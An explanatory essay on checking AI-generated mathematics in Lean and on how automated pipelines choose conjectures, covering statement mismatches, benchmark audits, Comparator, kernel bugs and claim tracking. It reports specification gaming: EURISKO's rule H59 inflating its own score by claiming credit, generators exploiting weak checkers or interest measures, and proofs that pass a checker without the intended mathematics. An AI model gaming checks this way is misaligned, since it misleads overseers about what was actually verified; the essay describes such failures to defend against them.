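Open problems in mathematics have no answer key, so the best external feedback is usually a Lean check of a complete proof. Many announcements of AI results now say that Lean has checked the proof. But Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, which can differ from the claim that the announcement makes in ordinary language.

A November 2026 post on Xena lists four questions to ask before accepting such an announcement, especially when an AI system wrote the code. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes them, the questions are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but it can't settle whether the statements match,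 because that depends on what people meant.

### Does the formal statement match the announced one?

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" for both a statement and its proof, but Lean keeps them separate. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the first section compiles as a statement, although nobody could prove it because it is false when the natural numbers include zero, as they do in Lean. If the formal statement had instead covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would have accepted a proof without any warning that the other cases were missing.

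In OpenAI's October 2026 release, about 290 results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the post's author suspects that some formalizations were unfinished at the time of release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. The post calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who sees Lean code beside the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

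Avoiding this problem doesn't confirm the other 250 or so results. For many of the papers, nobody had yet worked through all four questions when the post appeared, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Anyone fluent in Lean can quickly spot the error in the Fermat statement, because the statement is two lines long and uses only familiar notions. Those notions come from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose definitions human experts have checked carefully. Research statements often need notions that Mathlib doesn't contain yet, so someone has to define them. A mistake in one of these definitions changes what the theorem means, even though the text of the statement stays the same. One proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

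Xena's most striking example is the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem says that each one belongs to a known family or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formally verified proof. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of the sporadic groups. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

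The proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. If the code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. The post calls this by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. It is good evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that leaves some groups out, or a list entry broad enough to cover groups that don't belong there.

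### What audits of formal statements found

Researchers have measured how often formal statements contain errors, mostly in benchmarks for theorem provers. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited the proofs that the developers of three provers had released for miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. None of the 635 proofs from two of the provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B, contained a gap or relied on an unexpected axiom. However, 11 of Kimina's 197 proofs relied on a compiled program for a calculation that a stricter proof would leave to the kernel.

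The statements did less well, with an automatic comparison against the original wording flagging 15.2% of those in DeepSeek's test set as misaligned. The comparison scores how similar two texts are, so it can misjudge individual problems. Its overall rate was within 1.2 percentage points of a rate based on expert annotation, but the two methods may have flagged different problems.

There were no proofs to audit for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as proofs contained only the benchmark's statements, with a placeholder where each proof should have been.

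Another audit, *Ground False*, found far more errors. It checked 367 formal statements from the ProofNet benchmark using Lean, human review and a language model as judge. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were not false but didn't match the original problem, so 56% of the set was faulty. The 100 that are not false are a greater risk to a pipeline, since it may be able to prove them.

These rates show that formalizers often make such mistakes, even with fairly elementary mathematics. The rates don't apply directly to announced results, since a famous theorem attracts many more readers than a benchmark item. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) provides programs that detect some common defects, along with prompts for a model to look for the rest.

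Some developers leave the comparison entirely to models. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, one copy of GPT-5.5 writes the Lean statement and another translates it back into English without seeing the original problem. A panel of models then compares the translation with the problem. A second panel checks the Lean code for flaws that would let a proof succeed without the intended mathematics, such as assumptions that nothing can satisfy. Each panel has three copies of GPT-5.5 and three of Claude Opus 4.8. To pass, a statement needs at least two votes from each model on both panels.

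Requiring both families to agree is a sensible defence against shared errors. However, if one family falls one vote short, three new copies vote and the more favourable result counts. The second round will let through some bad statements that a single round would have stopped, for the same reason that resubmitting rejected conjectures does.

A larger attempt to have models check translations went badly. As Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen recount in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users soon objected. Meta's paper reported formalizing 56% of one book's target statements, but a reader who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

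### Statements written before the proof

One way to avoid these problems is to agree on the formal statement before anyone claims a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems. A person who writes a statement there has no proof to fit it to, so they aren't tempted to make it easier.

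Human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve every contribution. Contributors also add small test statements about new definitions. For instance, a definition of a prime number should include 7 and exclude 9. If Lean can prove otherwise, the definition is wrong. Such tests and basic facts make up 36.4% of the collection.

AI provers then try to prove and disprove the entries. When one succeeds, people inspect the result and usually find an error in the statement rather than a discovery, so a surprisingly easy proof is a warning. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements so far. Nearly half had misrepresented the original problem, but in some cases the original was wrong. Erdős Problem 978 is whether a polynomial has infinitely many values that are not divisible by a certain power of any prime. Attempts to formalize it showed that it needed extra conditions,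 including one that excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime power, for which the answer is obviously no.

When somebody announces a solution, others can test it against an existing statement of the problem. This has happened with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, both famous questions in geometry and algebra. It also happened with OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth outside force can make a flow "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official prize problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes two of them. OpenAI took its formal statement from Formal Conjectures and changed only things like notation and imports, so it can't have chosen a conveniently weak version.

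Vetting formal statements in advance still misses mistakes. When a mathematician used Aristotle, an AI prover, to solve Erdős Problem 124, the formal version of the problem contained an unintended assumption. Aristotle's proof happened not to use the assumption. If it had, Lean would have accepted a weaker result than the one announced.

When a problem asks for an answer, somebody has to look at the answer as well as the question, because Lean can accept an answer that is correct but useless. If the question is "What is the smallest n with this property?", the solver is meant to fill in a value for n and prove that it is right. Lean would also accept an answer that defined n as the smallest number with the property.

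### Does the code compile?

Code compiles if Lean can process all of it without errors. Anyone can check this for a short file in minutes. It was much harder for Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. Xena's post describes an attempt to compile the proof on a personal computer, which quickly ran out of memory. The code later compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, to which Anthropic had provided access.

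The author ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the computer, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. In theory, such a program could delete the user's files.

A build can also succeed without Lean checking the proof, if the build doesn't include the file that contains the main theorem. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes a check for this.

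### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. An honest proof may contain mistakes, while a malicious one is designed to mislead the user or exploit a fault in the system. The manual treats every unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even without any intent to deceive, because training can reward a model for output that the checker wrongly accepts.

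Lean is extensible, so a file can introduce new notation or change how Lean interprets the lines that follow. A statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem could then mean something else. The ordinary checks depend on the statement meaning what it appears to mean. Listing the axioms behind a proof reveals gaps and invented assumptions, but not a change in the statement's meaning.

Comparator, the tool that the manual recommends for such cases, separates the statement from the code that proves it:

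1. A person writes the statement, called the challenge, in a separate file that contains nothing from the solver. The person also lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as data.
3. Outside the sandbox, it loads this data and has the kernel check the proof again.
4. It accepts the solution only if the proved statement matches the challenge and the proof uses no axiom outside the list.

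If the challenge covers every n from 3 up and the solution proves only the case n = 4, Comparator rejects it. New notation in the solution makes no difference, because the theorem's meaning comes from the challenge file. But if the challenge wrongly allows a, b and c to be zero, Comparator will test solutions against the wrong theorem.

Benchmarks have started to use Comparator. In Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, people write each trusted statement once, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, also lists FormalQualBench, a benchmark for AI agents that formalize mathematics. Each problem is a small file with the necessary definitions and one main theorem for the agent to prove. FormalQualBench's developers want every proof to go through Comparator, so that an agent can't gain points by changing the theorem. FormalQualBench fixes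 the statements before the proofs arrive, while ProofGate looks for faults in proofs that developers have already published.

The Lean Language Reference lists what a user still relies on after Comparator accepts a proof: the logic behind Lean, the kernel that implements it, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the person who wrote the challenge.

### Could the kernel be wrong?

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that a bug in Lean's kernel let a false proof pass in July 2026 and that the developers fixed it within days. They have since invested heavily in independent checkers.

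Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, so it can never accept a proof of a contradiction if the set theory behind the consistency proof is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision from Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche isn't completely independent of the kernel it is meant to back up. The compiler used for con-leche could also contain a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler.

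Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about second checkers. Paulson, who has long worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. An independent checker had also accepted the false proof in July, though de Moura notes that the checker was out of date. The lack of recorded catches is weaker evidence than it may appear, since until recently few people ran a second checker and kernels rarely contained such errors. The new kernels were also released after Paulson's post and have only a short record so far.

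Even with a perfect kernel, a proof would still depend on Lean's logic. Earlier work had shown that this logic is consistent if and only if a slightly extended version of standard set theory is. The extension assumes infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who accepts that set theory therefore has no further reason to worry about Lean's logic for such statements.

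For most announced results, a mismatch between the formal and informal statements is a much more likely problem than a bug in the proof checker's kernel. Mismatches occur in ordinary code even when its writers try to be accurate, while a kernel bug matters only if a proof relies on it, either by chance or because a person or program searched for it.

### Does Lean check the prose proof?

Xena's questions are about whether a theorem is true. Readers may also assume that Lean has checked the argument printed in the paper, but Bastounis and colleagues show that a machine-checked proof doesn't guarantee this.

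When a model formalizes a written proof, it usually revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the code can pass only by departing from that argument.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and claimed that both factors were non-negative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. The Lean proof establishes the theorem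 but does not correct the errors in the written proof.

They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two places where the intermediate steps differ.

| | OpenAI's paper | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorem | Flow can blow up under a smooth outside force | Proved, with the statement from Formal Conjectures |
| Estimate in Lemma 8.6 | Uses m + 4 derivatives of the input | Proved with m + 5 derivatives |
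| Bound on a pressure term | Depends on the size of the difference between two flows | A different bound, which also depends on how steeply that difference varies |

Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation that turns one function, the input, into another, the output. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the output using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, so it is weaker. Both proofs split the input into waves of different frequencies and add up their contributions. In the paper, the contributions shrink at least as fast as the inverse third power of the frequency, which is just enough for a finite total in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative.

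This mismatch does not affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof reaches it with the weaker estimate. A specialist can also verify the paper's stronger estimate by hand with a short calculation. The difference in the pressure bound is more substantial. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses other inequalities, and the two bounds are hard to compare. To check the paper's bound, a referee has to read the paper's argument.

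Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, so the theorem is proved whatever a referee may find in OpenAI's paper. They also don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Their word "mistranslation" is a little harsh if OpenAI only wanted a formal proof of the theorem, since people who formalize proofs also rearrange them when another route is easier in Lean. But OpenAI describes the repository's contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could lead readers to think that Lean had checked every lemma as printed.

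### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the more ambitious claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a particular polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark looks trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, n doesn't exist and r has no meaning.

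Lean can accept the identity without a proof that n exists. By convention, its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function then sets n to 0 and r to 1, and the identity holds. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every such case whether n exists, even if it could solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program will eventually stop).

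The theorem rules out a translator that can always determine whether a text makes sense, but not one that requires a proof that n exists before using it and otherwise declines to translate the passage. Such a translator would reject some passages that make sense, as a sound checker may reject some true claims, but it would not use this default value in place of an n that doesn't exist. Similarly, programmers can prove that many particular programs stop, even though no method works for all programs. The problems with Meta's textbooks and the differences in the Navier–Stokes code are better evidence about present systems than the theorem is.

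Translating the Lean proof back into English would produce a written argument based on the one that Lean accepted, but the model could make mistakes in that direction too. Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to compare the English with the code.

### What people still have to read

Once a current version of Lean has accepted a proof through Comparator, people don't have to read the proof to believe the formal statement, even when the proof has 13 million lines. They still have to read the statement and any definitions it uses from outside a trusted library. For a problem from Formal Conjectures, reviewers have already done much of this. For the classification of finite simple groups, there are about 5,600 lines to read, and the best people to read them are specialists who would notice if a sporadic group had the wrong definition.

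Checking the claim also requires comparing the formal statement with the announcement, including its qualifications. OpenAI's code proves a Navier–Stokes theorem about flow with an outside force, so it would be wrong to cite that code for flow without one. For Lech's conjecture, the Lean check supports the paper's Corollary 5.4, but the proof of the full conjecture still needs a referee or more Lean code.

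A written proof needs ordinary review if people or an AI pipeline will learn its method or use its intermediate results. Later proofs that import a theorem from a Lean library can use only what the formal statement provides, so a proof that assumed the stronger version of Lemma 8.6 would fail to compile. But a model that reads the paper could use the four-derivative estimate in a new written argument as if Lean had verified it.

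Mistranslated definitions cause a different problem, because their errors can spread through the library. If a definition describes the wrong kind of object, every later theorem that uses it may have a valid proof and still be about the wrong thing. Running the kernel again will not reveal this, so people should first read the definitions that later work depends on most.

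## How should a pipeline choose which conjectures to pursue?

A pipeline can check every proof perfectly and still produce nothing worth reading. Once it has proved that n³ − n is a multiple of 3, it can prove the same of n³ − n + 3, n³ − n + 6, and so on forever, and Lean would accept each proof.

The pipeline needs a rule, separate from its checker, for deciding which conjectures are worth trying to prove and which theorems are worth keeping in the library. This rule has less information to work with than a checker, because the pipeline usually has to choose before anyone knows whether a conjecture is true. Selection mistakes are also harder to notice. A dull theorem wastes computing time and clutters the library but doesn't invalidate later proofs, and nobody finds out when the pipeline discards a good conjecture.

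### AM and its rules of interest

Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, was devoted almost entirely to selecting what to explore, and was not designed to prove anything (Lenat, 1976, *AM*). It started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and always ran the task with the best reasons. AM discarded new concepts that its rules rated as uninteresting, stored mildly interesting ones as notes on other concepts, and gave very interesting ones full records of their own, which made them a source of further tasks.

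Lenat (1982), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, gives examples of the rules. One rates an operation as more interesting if its inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing. Another proposes a looser version of a concept when the concept has a few examples but more than 90% of the cases tested fail. When AM tested random pairs of sets for equality, hardly any were equal, so it deleted part of the definition of equality. One result was the concept of two sets having the same length, which led AM to numbers. It then reached the primes by applying a rule about extreme cases to the divisors of a number.

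In its longest run, which took an hour of computing, AM defined 200 new concepts, and Lenat considered about half of them reasonable. Most of the relationships it found were trivial, but they included Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its choices then got worse because it had only set-theory rules to guide it through number theory, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

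It is hard to say how much of AM's success came from its rules of interest. When Lenat gave every concept the same starting score for worth, the results became noticeably worse but didn't collapse. Lenat later suggested another reason for the success, which was that AM made new concepts by editing short programs in LISP, a language so close to mathematics that a small edit to a useful definition often gives another useful one. Such edits stopped working as the definitions grew to half a page.

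### The EURISKO rule that took the credit

AM could not invent new rules, so Lenat built EURISKO, which treated its rules as concepts that other rules could modify. Each rule had a worth of up to about 1,000, which rose when the rule contributed to something valuable.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes H59, one of the first rules that the program wrote. H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, but Lenat could not see what made it so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard against them. He eventually solved the problem with a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change.

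Protected code stops a rule from editing its own score, but a generator can still exploit a poor measure of how interesting a conjecture is, just as it can exploit a weak checker.

People also did more of EURISKO's selecting than its reputation suggests. Its best-known success was winning a national tournament for designing fleets in a space war game, in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reviewed the runs about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting rules that seemed invalid and rewarding ones that seemed good. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

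### Cheap filters let false conjectures through

Current pipelines usually start with filters that a program can run in seconds. Lean rejects conjectures that are not well-formed. The pipeline then discards trivial ones, often by checking whether a standard tactic such as aesop, which combines simple proof steps automatically, can prove them. LeanConjecturer (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures, but only 3,776 (31%) were well-formed and could not be proved by aesop.

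A triviality filter raises the share of false conjectures, because it removes true ones that are easy to prove but can't remove false ones, which have no proof. Suppose 500 of 1,000 well-formed conjectures are true and the filter's tactic proves 350 of those. Of the 650 that remain, 500 are false, so the share of false conjectures has risen from 50% to 77%.

Passing these filters is therefore weak evidence of quality. In *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for problems as important as the Riemann hypothesis. All 20 candidates were well-formed. Neither Aesop nor a Lean command that searches for a library theorem that immediately settles the statement could prove any of them. A false or pointless statement could easily pass the same checks.

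### Graffiti and the tightest true inequality

Graph theory has the longest tradition of automated conjecturing. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed inequalities between invariants, which are numbers computed from a graph. For example, it conjectured that a graph's independence number (the size of the largest set of points with no links between them) is at least its radius (the fewest steps within which some point can reach every other). Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved this.

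Any finite table of graphs satisfies infinitely many inequalities, so Graffiti and its successors need rules for choosing among them. *AutoGraphForge* describes three that it inherited from this tradition:

- The Dalmatian rule discards an inequality if an accepted one is never weaker and is sometimes tighter. If x ≤ y is already on the list, x ≤ y + 1 adds nothing.
- The Morgan rule discards an inequality about a narrow class of graphs if the same inequality holds for a broader class.
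- The Touch rule ranks inequalities by the number of graphs in the table for which the two sides are equal.

Later programs find inequalities differently. TxGraffiti uses optimization to find the tightest bound of a given form, instead of trying formulas one by one. GraPHedron treats each graph as a point in space, with its invariants as coordinates, and derives conjectures from the faces of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A program can also fit a table too closely, for example by proposing an inequality with four terms and coefficients such as 0.31 and 0.42 that is true of every graph in the table but gives a mathematician no insight.

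### How AutoGraphForge got down to 6,522

AutoGraphForge, from September 2026, generates its conjectures with Graffiti3, a descendant of Graffiti. Graffiti3 proposes statements that hold for every graph in a small table. The pipeline then looks for counterexamples among 348,207 other graphs, including every connected graph with two to nine points and many unusual graphs that mathematicians have collected. If a conjecture survives, the pipeline tests it on randomly generated graphs, then runs search algorithms that try to build a counterexample link by link. Any counterexample goes into the small table, so the next round's conjectures have to be consistent with it.

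An early single-round trial produced 3,959 candidate conjectures, and the pipeline refuted 1,249 of them. Stored and randomly generated graphs provided the counterexamples for all but six. The search algorithms ran on default settings and might do better with tuning, but a good collection of graphs likely to be counterexamples was clearly useful.

For the main run, the pipeline divided 45 invariants among five separate searches. Each search ran until a round found no new counterexamples. Four searches took five rounds and the other took nine. The pipeline then merged the results.

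| Stage | Conjectures removed | Conjectures left |
|---|---|---|
| End of the five searches | | 8,281 |
| Counterexamples found by one search applied to the others' conjectures | 1,413 | 6,868 |
| Removal of duplicates | 346 | 6,522 |

The merge shows that surviving attempts at refutation does not prove a conjecture. All 8,281 conjectures had survived every test in their own search, but 17% failed when the pipeline tried counterexamples from the other four searches. A round without new counterexamples shows only that this particular search has stopped finding them.

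Testing a conjecture on every small graph doesn't show that it is true either. For example, one might conjecture that if every point in a graph has three links, and removing any one link never disconnects the graph, then the links can be coloured with three colours so that no two links of the same colour meet. This holds for every such graph with up to nine points but fails for the Petersen graph, which has ten. Any decent collection of test graphs includes the Petersen graph because it is famous, but most of the 11.7 million connected graphs with ten points are not, so a collection could miss a counterexample among them.

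None of the 6,522 surviving conjectures had gone through the proof stage when the paper appeared. The provers had passed only a trial on two trivial inequalities, one of which is that the smallest number of links at any point is at most the largest. The paper predicts that proof will be the hardest stage, partly because many of the conjectures use invariants that were not in the provers' training data.

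### New to a list of 559 results

AutoGraphForge checks whether each conjecture is already in a list of 559 known relations or follows from a combination of them. For instance, if x ≤ y and x ≤ z are known, then x ≤ ½y + ½z is not a discovery, because it is the average of the two. The pipeline uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to look for such combinations.

A conjecture that passes this filter is new only relative to the list. Some conjectures that passed are true by definition, such as the claim that a graph whose radius is at most some number k is connected. In this system, only connected graphs have a radius.

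The author checked the 100 survivors with the highest Touch ranking by hand and found that many of those marked as novel were trivial or followed from definitions. A program also classified the same 100. It labelled 49 as rediscoveries, two as consequences of stronger survivors and one as having an unnecessary condition. It labelled the other 48 "promising", which here means only that it detected no fault in them. The count of 49 rediscoveries doesn't fit the paper's statement that the filter recognized 33 among all the survivors.

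Nearly half of the top 100 inequalities in the Touch ranking were already known, so the ranking does seem to find the kind that mathematicians care about. However, it also favors the areas they have already studied most thoroughly.

Two of the conjectures were missing from the list and provable by hand. One is that if every point in a graph has the same number of links, r, the graph's annihilation number is never larger than its edge-cover number. The annihilation number is the largest k for which the k smallest link counts add up to no more than the total number of links. A graph with n points has rn/2 links, and k of the counts add up to rk, so the annihilation number is n/2, rounded down if necessary. The edge-cover number is the fewest links that together touch every point. Each link touches two points, so it takes at least n/2 of them. The paper doesn't present this result as a deep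 theorem, and it ranked only 177th by Touch.

### Conjectures that extend earlier theorems

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, November 2026) describes a system that starts from the literature instead of a table of examples. The system gives an AI agent a research paper and has it draw a Theorem Evolution Graph, in which each point is a theorem, recorded as a setting, a set of assumptions and a conclusion. An arrow runs from an earlier theorem to one that builds on it, with a note of what changed and what new idea the change required. The agent follows citations backward and forward from the paper, looks for a natural next step, and drops any candidates that it finds have already been proved or posed.

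One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses, the losing positions eventually follow the original pattern again, shifted by a whole number. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave this paper to their agent and to an unconstrained one. Both agents tried to extend the theorem to a larger family of games and found that whole-number shifts failed. The unconstrained agent went back to ordinary Wythoff Nim and proposed a refinement there. The other agent recorded the failure, followed the citations to a 2009 paper where the shift was a fraction, and proposed a conjecture that covers both theorems.

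An AI referee then assesses each conjecture for clarity, correctness, novelty, difficulty and significance. Its instructions allow four outcomes:

| Outcome | When the referee gives it |
|---|---|
| Proceed | It has no major or blocking objection. |
| Revise | It has a major objection but no blocking one, and can write a specific revision that would make the conjecture worth pursuing. |
| Stop | It has a blocking objection, for example that the conjecture is false, already known or routine. |
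| Cannot assess | It could not check enough to decide, and must say what is missing. |

The referee needs evidence for a favourable verdict. To call a conjecture new, it has to cite the closest earlier results and explain how the conjecture differs. To call one hard, it has to describe its own attempt at a proof and where it got stuck. Without this evidence, it has to answer that it cannot assess the point, so ignorance doesn't count as approval. A model from another family checks every major or blocking objection. Being routine is a blocking objection, but having an easy proof is by default only a minor one, so a conjecture can be easy to prove and still worth pursuing.

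Three models then compared the two agents' conjectures for each of 30 papers, giving 90 comparisons. They preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture in 50, the other agent's in 29, and had no consistent preference in 11. They rated the graph-building agent's conjectures as more significant, ambitious and insightful, but less plausible, as one would expect of bolder claims.

If all the comparisons were independent, a result this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02). But three models judging the same pair are likely to agree, and p rose to 0.13 when Kambhamettu and colleagues treated each paper as one observation. A mathematician collaborating on the project also compared the conjectures for 12 papers they had co-written, without knowing which agent had produced which. They preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture for eight papers and the other agent's for four. Tossing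 a coin for each paper would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. The results lean towards the graph but don't establish that it helps, and nobody has yet proved any of the conjectures.

### Who should judge interest?

The solver's success rate is the easiest measure to compute. Self-play Theorem Prover rewards conjectures that its prover can only just prove, and R-Zero keeps questions on which its solver's answers partly disagree. This makes sense for giving a model useful practice during training, but success rate is a poor measure of mathematical interest. Multiplying two long numbers by hand is difficult but uninteresting, and a rule that requires the solver to succeed occasionally would exclude every famous open problem.

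A model can consider much more, including the existing literature and what a proof would make possible, but it can also rate conjectures too highly. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that their judges may favour certain writing styles or conjectures that merely sound ambitious, and a generator trained against such a judge would learn to produce conjectures with those features.

In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin proposed a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. They suggest that a good body of theorems is a compact summary of everything provable. It should be short to write down, and many other true statements should be provable from it in a few steps. By this standard, a lemma that takes 40 lines to state and prove is valuable if it shortens each of 30 other proofs by 10 lines, because it saves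 260 lines overall.

Lean can confirm that the shorter proofs are valid, so a lemma can't score well on this measure just because it sounds important. But someone has to choose which proofs to count. If the pipeline's own proofs count, it can make any lemma look useful by generating many uninteresting theorems that depend on it. H59 did something similar. The proofs should therefore come from outside the pipeline, for example from Mathlib. The measure also takes time to produce a result, and a simple count of citations would miss some of the benefit. In the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, the accumulated theorems helped the model prove its target, although the published proof cited none of them.

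Mathematicians can recognize a good question before anyone has used the answer, and they will decide whether to work on it, but they can't read 6,522 conjectures. A pipeline could sensibly use success rates to choose training problems, use models to discard conjectures with specific, checkable faults, and then let mathematicians choose from a short list. The choices can be judged afterwards by how useful the conjectures are in later proofs. How much of the choosing to leave to models depends on how well their choices match those of mathematicians.

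### How often models and mathematicians agree

The evidence on this is thin. In the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the majority of the three models agreed with the mathematician on 9 of 12 papers, or 75%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Given how often each side preferred the graph-building agent, random choices would match about 53% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the remaining agreement that the judges achieved:

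κ = (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.47.

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.47 is moderate. But with only 12 papers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%, and the low end is no better than chance.

The study also used only one mathematician, so it can't show how often two mathematicians would agree with each other. If they would also agree on about 75% of the pairs, the models already predict one mathematician's taste as well as a colleague would, but if they would agree on 95%, the models are much less accurate than a colleague.

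The older systems offer even less evidence. Lenat reports that EURISKO considered about a thousand new mathematical concepts and rated 200 as interesting, and that people who inspected those 200 agreed. Their agreement doesn't show how many of the other 800 or so were also interesting.

A better study would need only about 290 pairs of conjectures to measure an agreement rate of around 75% to within five percentage points. Several mathematicians should judge each pair, and the pairs should include some conjectures that the pipeline's filters rejected.

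## How can proved and unproved claims be kept apart?

A pipeline that has run for a while holds conjectures it is still testing, claims that a trained judge has accepted, theorems that Lean has checked, and theorems whose proofs use some of the others. If it stores them all as plain sentences, nobody can tell them apart later. The remedy is to keep a record with each claim. A useful record contains:

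- the exact statement, in Lean if there is a formal version
- the status, such as conjecture, established or refuted
- the check behind that status, for example a Lean proof or tests on particular values
- the person or program that ran the check
- the other claims that the proof relies on

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, noze's commentary on OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results, describes a file in the release called formalization.yaml. The file lists twelve main results, each with the name of its Lean theorem, the file that contains the theorem and the axioms it uses. Anyone who wants to compare the Lean code with the papers can therefore start from twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so readers know that AI agents have looked at the work and that peer review has not begun.

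### The claim graph in pAI/MSc

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that keeps such records while it works. The system turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mostly in machine learning theory, using 23 specialized AI agents and, if all goes well, at most ten human interventions. When its theorem-proving agents are switched on, they share a claim graph, a file that tracks each claim's status and the claims it depends on. The five possible statuses follow the order of the agents' work.

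| Status | What the agents have done | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Added the claim to the graph | It is a conjecture |
| Proved | Drafted a proof | It is still a conjecture |
| Verified | Looked for logical gaps and missing cases, and run numerical checks | Models have accepted the proof |
| Transcribed | Copied the accepted proof into the paper | Nothing further |
| Failed | Given up on the claim or its proof | The claim may be true or false |

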